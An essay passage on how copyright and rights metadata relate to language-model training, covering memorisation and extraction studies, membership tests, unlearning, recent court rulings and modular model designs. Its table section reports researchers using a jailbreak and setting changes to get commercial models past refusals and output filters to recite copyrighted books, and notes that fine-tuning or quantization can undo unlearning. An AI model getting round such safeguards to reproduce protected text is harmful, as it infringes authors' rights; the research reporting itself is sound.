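- x_i is one of the n sequences in the batch, and x_t is one token in a sequence. Tokens are the short fragments into which software splits text.
- p is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the tokens before it.
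- L, the loss, adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. It is small when the model gives a high probability to the words that really come next.
- ∇L, the gradient, is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Σ_i and 1/n average it over the batch.
- η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

None of these symbols stands for an owner, a licence or a web address. Suppose a developer has two corpora with the same text in the same order, but the field for the translated novel reads "reserved" in one and "licensed" in the other. The developer trains a model on each with the same random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. Both runs start from the same θ and draw the same first batch, so the first update is the same. The same holds at every later step, so both runs end with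 the same weights. Practical training methods also keep running averages of earlier gradients, but these too come only from the text.

The two finished models are identical, so no test of the weights could show which corpus had the reservation. A passage also produces the same gradient whether the developer copied it from the newspaper's website, a licensed e-book or a pirate collection, so no one can tell from the weights whether the developer had the lawful access that Article 4 requires.

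Two runs with the same seed can differ slightly, because processors may add numbers in a different order and round the results differently. *eTracer* (2026), a paper on matching statements to evidence, reports repeated runs that ended in bit-identical weights on matching hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that PyTorch, a widely used training software, does not generally guarantee this across different types of processor or software versions. Rounding differences have nothing to do with the rights field, so they don't weaken the argument.

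A rights field affects the weights if the developer uses it to choose the training text. Leaving out reserved documents or showing licensed ones twice changes the batches. The weights reflect that choice but not the reason for it, so a model whose developer respected a novel's reservation looks the same as one whose developer never came across the novel.

### Source labels in the training text

The other exception is a record written into the text itself. Some developers do this with a document's source because it makes training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The labels were left out for the last 10%, because models that had always seen a label did worse without one. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of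 that name, describes a longer label giving the type of content, language, subject and source. The model first learned to predict the label as well as the text. Later, the loss skipped the label's tokens, but the model still used them to predict the text that followed.

A developer could put "rights: reserved" in the same place, and two corpora with different labels would then produce different weights, but there is little technical reason to do so. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that with detailed labels, such as a page's address or a fine-grained quality score, a model trained on 60 billion tokens reached the performance that otherwise took 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference, and a rights field with three or four possible values is very coarse.

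The model would learn a statistical association from such a label. "Rights: reserved" might come before novels and news reports more often than before encyclopedia articles. A user who typed "rights: public domain" would probably get text more like a Victorian novel, but could still get a sentence from the translated novel. Software can check an indecs prohibition against a log of what somebody did, but it can't check a lower probability this way, because a probability isn't an event. The association is also hard to correct. If the publisher withdrew its reservation in June 2027, a clerk could update a database in a minute, but the association would stay in the model's weights.

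Models already learn one kind of rights statement, the copyright notice at the front of a book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama models on books published after their training ended. Apart from some popular quotations, the models could not reproduce the text, but they could complete the copyright notice, because so many other books carry nearly the same one. A model's ability to write a book's copyright notice therefore does not show that it holds a record of who owns the book.

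### How much text could fit

A calculation of average storage suggests that hardly any of a work can survive training. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about one billion weights. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 4 trillion tokens and then another 50 billion. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 16 billion bits, or about 0.004 bits for each training token. A novel of 100,000 words has roughly 133,000 tokens, so its share is about 66 bytes, enough for one short sentence. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the novel's share is about 1.2 kilobytes, which is less than a page.

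The average would be a good guide only if every token got an equal share. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, enough for a million novels compressed to 140 kilobytes each if the model kept nothing else. How much of that space goes to one book depends on how often its words occur in the corpus and how hard they are to predict from general knowledge of the language. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into OLMo's last stage of training up to 32 times, and the model's predictions of a paper improved almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. Removing duplicates reduces this effect, but a famous novel still turns up in thousands of quotations, excerpts and study guides, while the translated novel may occur once.

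### What researchers have recovered

Memorisation is a property of a model's weights, and extraction is getting the model to reproduce what it has memorised. Researchers treat a long extracted passage as proof of memorisation, because it could only have come from the weights. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the text was not memorised, since a different prompt might have worked.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 books from the pirated collection Books3. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This test is demanding because a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

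Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. In most of the 200 books they tested, the memorised passages they found covered less than 2% of the text, but they covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of *Beloved*. The figure for *Beloved* rose to nearly 80% when they gave the model 800 tokens at a time instead of 50, so low figures may understate what the weights contain. The results also varied by developer. Models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba reached only 4% and 6% for *The Alchemist*. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the whole of the *Harry Potter* book almost word for word when given its opening words.

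Companies that sell access to a model usually filter its output and train it to refuse such requests. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their best single run on *Harry Potter* for each model.

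| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The figures are not a ranking of the models, because the settings differed. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused the opening request until Ahmed and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied at once, but the team still had to adjust settings to avoid output filters, including Gemini's block on reciting copyrighted text. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, which reflects its refusals more than what its weights retain. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and the team recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.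 Newer models have since replaced all four.

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby* and *1984*. Anyone may copy the first two. *1984* is still protected in the United States, but it has been out of copyright in Britain and the EU since 2021 because George Orwell died in 1950. The same output could therefore infringe copyright in New York but not in Paris. Nothing in the weights distinguishes the two cases, so a user would need an outside record of the author's date of death and each country's rules.

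A third study reported much higher figures, which are disputed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book, counting every run of five or more matching words in any of 100 attempts at each passage.

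Cooper (2026), who worked on both of the other extraction studies, rejects this measure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper points out that the usual minimum match is about 37 words, and that a capable model can produce five-word matches by chance or by rearranging words from the summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was 20–51% although no single attempt matched more than 20 words in a row.

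Liu and colleagues' paper now breaks the matches down by length, and the results largely support the criticism. When they fine-tuned the models on one author and tested them on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of 50 or more. Those long runs made up a little under 3% of a typical book, similar to what Cooper and colleagues found for most books in Llama. There were again large exceptions, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where long runs covered 69% of the book in GPT-4o. Coverage was also higher for books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads.

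Any model trained on the translated novel will probably retain little more than scattered phrases from it, unless the novel becomes a bestseller. It is for the courts to decide whether weights that contain most of a book count as a copy of it.

### Testing whether a model saw a work

A publisher that cannot extract its novel from a model may still want to know whether the developer trained on it. A membership test estimates this from how well the model predicts the text, since a model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better. But some texts are easy to predict even if they were not in the training data. Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy as the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

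Early tests for whether a text was in a model's training data seemed more accurate than they were, because they compared old Wikipedia articles, which were in the data, with new ones, which were not. Articles from different years use different words, and *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple classifier that identified 94.7% of the old articles, with 5% false alarms, without using the model at all. The paper removes this flaw by drawing both groups from the same shuffled corpus, one from before a given point in training and the other from after it. Six published tests then scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, no better than chance.

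Stronger tests compare the model with others trained without the text. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many such models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their tests did better than chance, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Banaei and colleagues then made conditions favourable to the test in almost every way. They repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the original data order, but inserted one document, chosen by a coin toss, from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. Their comparison model was the institute's own release, which was trained on nearly all the same data but not the inserted documents.

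With that ideal comparison, the accuracy for a document seen once was 0.767. But when Banaei and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% of the documents not in the training data, the test identified only 3.8% of the documents that were, or 8.8% with a refined score. If a publisher tested 10,000 works and the developer had trained on 1,000 of them, a test with the 3.8% detection rate would correctly identify 38 and wrongly flag 90, so most of the flagged works would not have been used in training.

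Training is much easier to detect on a collection than on a single work. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a group of documents 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher could therefore learn more about its whole list than about any one title. It would need similar texts that were certainly not in the training corpus, and a close comparison model. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when their comparison model was the publicly available one from just before the last stage of training. Outsiders usually have no such model for closed commercial systems.

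A developer can also weaken the evidence on purpose. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original texts. Membership tests on the originals became much less accurate, and Ertan and colleagues conclude that such tests are not enough on their own to prove that a company trained on a work. Even a perfect test could show that the novel's words were in the corpus, but not which copy they came from or whether a reservation applied to that copy.

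### Tracing outputs to the corpus

If the developer has kept the corpus, there is no need to guess from the weights what it contained. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models, finds stretches of words that also occur in the training data, and shows the matching documents within seconds.

An exact search does not produce false alarms the way a membership test does, since the words are either in the corpus or not, but it misses a lot. Liu and colleagues searched two public web corpora, totalling over 8 trillion tokens, for the longest passages they had extracted. An exact search failed to find about 90% of passages longer than 150 words, but only about 13% were still missing when they ignored capitals and punctuation. Some passages were bound to be missing because these were not the corpora behind the tested models,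 but the difference between the two searches shows how much trivial changes affect the results. Neither search would find paraphrases or translations.

A match also does not prove that a particular document caused the output. The model may have learned a famous sentence from any of a hundred pages, or composed a common phrase independently. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate collection, which makes it likely that developers trained on full copies but does not prove it.

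For rights metadata, tracing is still the most promising of these methods. If the corpus has a rights field for each document, a match leads to the publisher's reservation or the encyclopedia article's share-alike licence. This link depends on the corpus and its index, not the model's weights, so it is available only for models whose developers have kept both, and outsiders can check it only if the corpus is public.

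### Estimating each work's influence

Tracing finds similar words, while influence estimates are meant to measure how much the model would differ if it had been trained without one work. Reliable estimates would let a developer pay authors licence fees in proportion to what their works contributed.

The most direct way to measure a work's effect on a model is to train the model twice, with and without the work, but this takes too much computation to do for every work. Influence functions take less. They compare the gradient from a training document with the gradient from an output and adjust for how the rest of the training data constrains the weights. They assume that training has settled into a stable minimum and that removing one document would move the weights only slightly. Large language models do not reliably meet the first condition, and computing the adjustment for billions of weights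 requires further approximations.

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, seeing a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, though the effect varied a great deal between documents. Scientific papers outside the inserted set gained about 4% simply because other papers were inserted, so one paper contributed less than papers as a group. The experiment covered only the last stage of training a small model, and it measured how well the model predicts a work, not how much the work improves its answers. But a royalty scheme that paid for each work separately would have to measure effects of about this size, so paying a publisher or a collecting society for a whole catalogue looks more practical.

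### What a late opt-out would take

Suppose the translated novel's publisher reserves its rights after a developer has trained a model on the novel. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, consider an opt-out ineffective at that point. The developer can easily leave the novel out of its next corpus, but removing it from the existing model is difficult.

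The only method certain to work is to delete the novel and train again. A developer that has saved checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in training) could restart from the last one before the novel appeared. Banaei and colleagues needed to repeat only about 1% of OLMo's training, because their documents were all in the last stage. In an ordinary run, works are spread at random, so removing one that occurs once would mean repeating half of the training on average. With 1,000 such works, the first would typically appear a thousandth of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat almost everything. It would also have to redo the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training does not remove the trace by itself, since 89% of the average effect of seeing a document survived it in OLMo.

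Unlearning adjusts the weights of a trained model to try to make it behave as if it had never seen the novel, without the expense of retraining. One common method reverses the sign in the update formula for the unwanted text, so each step makes the model worse at predicting the novel, while ordinary steps on other text preserve its general abilities.

A work's text often remains in a model after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested several unlearning methods that tried to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a routine way to reduce the memory a model needs, raised the figure to 83%. To avoid damaging the model, the methods had changed the weights so little that rounding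 cancelled many of the changes.

Evidence on ordinary safety training supports this. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B both before and after the training that made it an assistant. Liu and colleagues extracted a run of up to 2,680 words from the first version. Their coverage score was 92% for the first version and between 10% and 25% for the second, but rose to between 50% and 80% after they fine-tuned the second on Haruki Murakami's novels. Cooper criticises this score but accepts that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text again. A publisher told that its novel has been "unlearned" would therefore need to know what attempts the developer made to recover the text. The publisher could not easily check for itself, because the membership tests it would use barely work.

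An output filter is a more modest alternative. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it would have recited. The filter doesn't change the weights. It compares the output with reference texts, so the company has to keep some form of the book to block it. Unlike the weights, a list of blocked books can include an owner, a date and a country, and the company can update it when a reservation changes.

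A filter works only while the company runs the model itself. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025, according to Cooper and colleagues. If Meta retrained the model without *Harry Potter*, those copies would still contain the book.

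## Whether terms can be attached to the model

Model weights have no field for a rights statement, but a company could publish one alongside them, as a publisher supplies a catalogue entry with a book. That record would have to link the model to the works used to train it. In indecs, a transforming event links an old creation to a new one, as when a translator makes an English text from a Polish one. If training is also a transforming event, a complete record of the model would list those works and their terms.

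### Training as a transforming event

Rust and Bide define a transforming event as one that makes a new creation "including elements of at least one existing creation". Training fits the definition if four premises hold:

1. Training is an event. The developer is its agent, the works in the corpus are inputs, and it happens at a time and place.
2. The weights are a creation. Rust and Bide's examples of created things run from a nail to a computer file, so the bar is low.
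3. The event uses existing creations.
4. The weights include elements of at least one of them.

The first three are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on what counts as an element, which Rust and Bide address most helpfully in a passage about abstract works. They give a storyline, a melody and an arrangement of words as examples of "elements of expression", which they say are what copyright covers. They admit that the features by which people recognise a common work are elusive.

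If any lasting effect counts as an element, the model includes elements of every document in the corpus, because each one moves the weights slightly. But a table of word frequencies compiled from a thousand novels would then include elements of all thousand, which few people would accept. On a stricter reading, an element is expression that somebody could recognise. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book, so it would include elements of that book but probably none of the translated novel.

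The definition requires only one such work. Almost any large model has memorised something, if only a standard copyright notice, so its training was a transforming event even on the stricter reading. But that doesn't make the novel a source, so a record could list *Harry Potter* as a "source creation" and the novel merely as a creation that the developer used. This is open to argument, because Rust and Bide also define a source creation as one that is "the basis for another", and a work can be the basis for another without any recognisable part of it surviving.

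The framework allows a record to state how much of a source a new creation includes. Rust and Bide's example is 15 seconds of a recording in a soundtrack. For a model, the measured amount depends on the test, since longer prompts recovered far more of *Beloved* from Llama. The figure therefore belongs in an assertion that also gives the tester's name, the date and the method.

Calling training a transforming event would not make any terms binding. A translator needs the author's permission because copyright law requires it, not because of how a database classifies translation. Whether a developer needs permission for the weights is also a legal question, which courts have begun to answer.

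### What the courts have decided

On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, OpenAI argued that its models GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored no particular texts and only reflected statistical correlations learned from the whole data set. GEMA, the collecting society, compared the model to a database. According to the law firm Freshfields, nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. When a user asked for the words of the song "Atemlos", ChatGPT gave a few correct lines and then invented the rest.

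According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the judges held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, and that repeating them to a user was a further one. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) stresses that the court accepted the mining exception for training that does not lead to memorisation, a point many commentators missed. Under this rule, whether a training run was lawful depends partly on its result. A developer can reduce the risk by removing duplicates, but cannot be sure what the model has memorised until somebody tests it.

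The same chamber extended this reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about a song generator. Conventus Law reports that the chamber prohibited four acts involving six compositions, including reproducing them in Germany through memorisation in the model and offering the model to the public. The chamber also applied American law to the copying for training in the United States and rejected fair use. Suno can appeal.

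Critics reject the view that memorisation amounts to reproduction. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the OpenAI ruling misreads how machine learning works, and Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction. Imperceptibility is a weak objection on its own, since nobody can hear the song in an MP3 file without software, and EU law defines the reproduction right broadly, to cover copies "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The probabilistic objection is stronger because an MP3 file produces the same song each time, whereas a model may produce three right lines and ten wrong ones. A court therefore has to decide how much of a song a model must output, and how reliably, before its weights count as containing it.

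A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any took place in Britain. It still argued that the model, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. British law treats an imported article as infringing if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, and Getty said that training in Britain would have done so. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, as a model is. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that a model which has never stored or reproduced the pictures is not one. Getty has taken this point to the Court of Appeal.

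The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the facts differed.

| Case | Evidence that the work was in the weights | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Simple prompts produced the lyrics | The weights reproduce the lyrics, and the mining exception does not cover this | First-instance judgment |
| *Getty v Stability AI* | None; Getty did not argue that the finished model stored its pictures | The model is not an infringing copy | Under appeal |
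| *Like Company v Google* | None, and no evidence of training on the articles | The training questions are hypothetical; the mining exception covers training as a rule | Advocate General's opinion, not binding |

A British court could follow Smith's reasoning and still find an infringing copy in a model that recites a song. It would have to decide whether to treat memorisation as storage, as the Munich judges did.

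The Like Company case could have produced an answer for the whole EU, but Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice not to give one. Rijo (2026) counts 240 numbered points in his opinion in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Szpunar deals separately with the copying before and during training and with "the trained model in itself", both under a heading stating that using works for training involves reproducing them. He concludes that the mining exception covers the reproductions made for training, and that the "three-step test" does not require a different reading. This test, from international copyright treaties, limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its owner.

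In Cornelißen's account, Szpunar sets two limits. Developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or bypass technical protection, and they must respect valid opt-outs. The judges do not have to follow the opinion. They began deliberating after it and had not given judgment by early December 2026.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find little help in the statute or earlier cases for deciding whether a model contains a copy of a work. They predict that American courts will find a copy only if it is straightforward to extract, and call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

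Their test would give different results for different works in one model, and perhaps for one work over time. Llama 3.1 70B continues *Harry Potter* from its opening words, which seems straightforward, but getting the same book out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a jailbreak, which arguably is not. If a researcher later finds an easier prompt, a model that previously contained no copy may now contain one, even though its weights haven't changed. A record of the works in a model would therefore need a date for each entry and continued testing.

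### The public summary of training content

No such record of works exists for any large commercial model. In the EU, the nearest thing is the public summary that the AI Act requires. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar refers to this summary when he considers how owners can check that developers respect their opt-outs.

The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A provider describes its public and private data sets and lists all the large public ones. For data it scraped from the web, it names its crawlers, says when it collected the data, describes the content, and lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The template is meant to protect trade secrets while giving owners enough information to use their rights.

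Suppose a developer scraped 30 million domains. A large company would list three million of them, and a small one would list 1,000. The encyclopedia's domain would appear on either list because it supplies so much text, but neither list would include the article or its licence. The newspaper that published the excerpt from the novel might be on the long list, but that would show only that the developer scraped the newspaper, not that it collected that page or kept it after filtering. A blog that quoted the novel would probably be missing from both lists.

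The pirated copy is easier to find if it came from a public data set large enough to list by name, as Books3 was. The publisher could then search the data set itself. A licensed e-book would fall under a general description of private data. The library's scan might be listed under the library's domain or within a public collection of old books, or it might not be listed at all.

The most useful entry for an opt-out may be the period of collection. The novel's publisher reserved its rights on 1 March 2026. If the summary shows that the crawl ended in 2025, the publisher knows that no crawler could have found its reservation. If the crawl ran until June 2026, the publisher has reason to ask further questions. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer such questions about works on particular domains.

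Model documentation can be more exact, because its writer can choose how much detail to give. On Hugging Face, a model's description page, or "model card", has fields for its licence, its training data sets and any model it was adapted from. SPDX, a format for describing software and data sets, has a "trainedOn" relationship that links a model to each data set it was trained on. A reader could follow the link to the data set's record and from there, in principle, to a reservation on a single file.

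In practice the chain is usually incomplete, since few models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The links also record only what a model was trained on. A model card that lists a Wikipedia data set does not show whether the model can reproduce the encyclopedia article or retains nothing from it. An indecs record for the novel would name the English text, its owners, the right, the country and the dates. The EU summary gives only a domain, and the model card gives only a data set, which may contain millions of works with different owners.

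### Whether share-alike and credit follow the article

The encyclopedia article's licence, CC BY-SA, requires credit and share-alike. Some volunteers believe that these terms should bind a model trained on their work. They wrote for free on the understanding that whatever others built from the text would stay open, and in their view a company that sells access to a closed model benefits from their work without meeting that condition. The legal argument is that the model is an adaptation of the text. If so, share-alike would require a developer that distributes the model to release it under CC BY-SA or a compatible licence.

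Developers have two main answers. First, they do not need the licence if they copy under the mining exception or, in the United States, fair use. Second, the licence defines an adaptation as something that changes the original in a way that needs the copyright owner's permission, and weights that contain no recognisable part of the article do not obviously meet that definition.

Share-alike also works badly at the scale of a training corpus. Suppose a corpus contains one article under CC BY-SA and another under CC BY-NC-SA, which adds a ban on commercial use. Each licence requires adaptations to carry its own terms, and the two sets are incompatible. If the model were an adaptation of both articles, nobody could lawfully distribute it. A supporter of share-alike could consistently reply that the developer should have left out one of the articles, but few of the volunteers can have intended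 that.

The Munich ruling gives the volunteers a better argument, but not for everything they want. If a model has memorised the article, and the mining exception does not cover memorisation, then a developer in Germany needs a licence for the copy in the weights. The only licence available is CC BY-SA, so its conditions apply to that copy. But a word-for-word copy is not an adaptation, and the licence does not extend share-alike to other material that someone merely distributes alongside the work. The developer would have to credit the volunteers and could not add restrictions to the article, but would not have to open the rest of the model.

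Credit is also the easier term to meet. The licence accepts any reasonable form of credit, including a link to a page with the authors' names. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles. At 60 bytes per address, a file with links to all of them would take up 420 megabytes, or 0.3% of the size of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. A developer could publish this file with the model. Crediting the relevant authors in each answer is much harder, because nobody can reliably trace an answer to the articles that shaped it.

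### Models with removable parts

Terms are hard to attach to a model because every work it is trained on affects the same weights. Some designers avoid this problem by keeping different sources in different parts of the system.

SILO, a research design from 2023, trains the model only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. Other text goes into a separate store, which the model searches when it answers. An owner who objects can have a work deleted from the store without retraining the model, and because the system looks up particular passages, it can show which ones it used. On text unlike its training data, the model alone did much worse than one trained on a broader corpus, but adding the store closed about 90% of that gap.

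FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in July 2025, keeps the weights trained on each owner's texts in a separate block. It is a "mixture of experts", a model in which a small router sends each token to a few of several blocks of weights. The institute first trains a shared model on public data. An owner then copies one of its blocks and trains the copy on its own texts, using its own computers, while the shared part stays fixed. The owner hands over the block but never the texts. Whoever assembles the model combines the blocks without training them jointly and gives the router a description of each. They can withdraw a block by leaving it out.

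The institute tested FlexOlmo with seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, code and creative writing. The full model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for any one token. It did better than any of the separately trained models, and about 10% better on common benchmarks than models merged in two other ways. When the team left out the news block, performance fell on a news task and was largely unaffected on unrelated tasks.

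This design lets someone attach terms to part of a model. Each block is a separate file that can have its own identifier, owner, licence and end date, which is the functional granularity that Rust and Bide asked for. Suppose the London publisher trains a block on its whole list and licenses it until 2029. The agreement names the block, and the AI company removes the file when the agreement ends. Nobody has to estimate how much the publisher's books contributed to the shared weights, and the publisher can price the block by comparing the model's results with and without it.

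This approach has practical limits. A block covers a collection, so if the translator withdraws from the publisher's deal, the publisher has to train the block again without the novel, though that costs far less than retraining the model. Removing the block also does nothing about a pirated copy of the novel in the shared public data. If the AI company has distributed the block for people to download, users can still load the file after its end date. An owner also needs enough text to train a useful block, which favours publishers and collecting societies over a single translator. FlexOlmo was also much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose developers have not publicly adopted the approach.

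### Permission at the time of use

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking permission when a user makes a request. They consider permission for training a bad deal for owners, because a single yes or no covers every future use of the model. A song's value to listeners also has little to do with its value as a training sample. Their design refuses permission by default. Software agents work out what the user is trying to make and compare it with the conditions rightholders have set.

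The novel's publisher could allow a student to request a summary, let a theatre adapt one chapter for a fee, and refuse sequels, whereas a recitation filter can only block output. The indecs model is well suited to these terms because a request and a permission have the same form. The system could also log each request, giving the publisher a record of use and a basis for payment, which training never provides.

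Hutiri and colleagues use music as their case study, where a track may have several singers, a songwriter and a producer with different wishes. Music is a good choice because requests for it often name an artist. A request for "a sad story about a lighthouse" names nobody, so the software would have no one's conditions to check, even if much of the model's skill comes from novelists who refused. The check would also sometimes enforce more than the law requires, because Hutiri and colleagues want artists to control their style, which copyright does not usually protect. A company would have to agree to that restriction voluntarily. The check works only on the company's own servers, and the company that runs it also profits from the answer.

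### Distillation and synthetic data

All these records assume that someone can list the texts behind a model. The list breaks when a developer trains a model on another model's output. Such output is called synthetic data. In distillation, the aim is to pass the abilities of one model, the "teacher", to another, the "student", which is often smaller. A developer with full access to the teacher can use its probabilities directly:

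```
L_student = − Σ_t Σ_v p_teacher(v | x_1 ... x_(t−1)) log p_student(v | x_1 ... x_(t−1))
```

The variable v runs over every token in the vocabulary. In ordinary training, the loss measures how well the model predicts the token an author wrote next, while in distillation it measures how closely the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The novelist's words may not appear in the student's data, although they helped set the probabilities the student copies. A developer who can buy only the teacher's answers, not its probabilities, trains on them as ordinary text.

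In the earlier example, a teacher trained on the translated novel wrote short stories, and another company trained a student on them. The EU template asks providers about synthetic data and the models that generated it, so the student's summary might name the teacher. The publisher could then look up the teacher's summary and find the newspaper's domain in it. It would still have to guess whether the excerpt affected the teacher, whether that effect reached the stories, and whether the student kept it. Each step loses detail, and training another model on the student's output would add one more. Hutiri and colleagues conclude that by the second or third generation the original rightholders can no longer be traced.

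A fine-tuned model, unlike the student, has a clear link to its source. In indecs terms it would be a modification of the original model, and its developer knows which model was modified.

The test used in Munich does not need a list of sources. If the teacher recites a song in its synthetic data and the student learns it, GEMA can prompt the student directly to find out whether the lyrics are in its weights. This helps the owners of famous works, which models memorise, but does little for the translator. Credit, share-alike and payment, however, all depend on knowing where the text came from.

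Some licence terms apply to a model's output, but the developer sets them. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who trains another model on its output and distributes that model to start its name with "Llama". Meta can impose this because the user accepted its licence. When the publisher licenses the novel, it could similarly prohibit the licensee from letting anyone train on the model's output. The prohibition would bind only the licensee, who would have to write it into every customer's contract and then find out which customers had ignored it. The volunteers who wrote the encyclopedia article have no contract with Meta, and a student model trained on Llama's summary of their article need not mention them, even though it must carry Meta's brand in its name if distributed.
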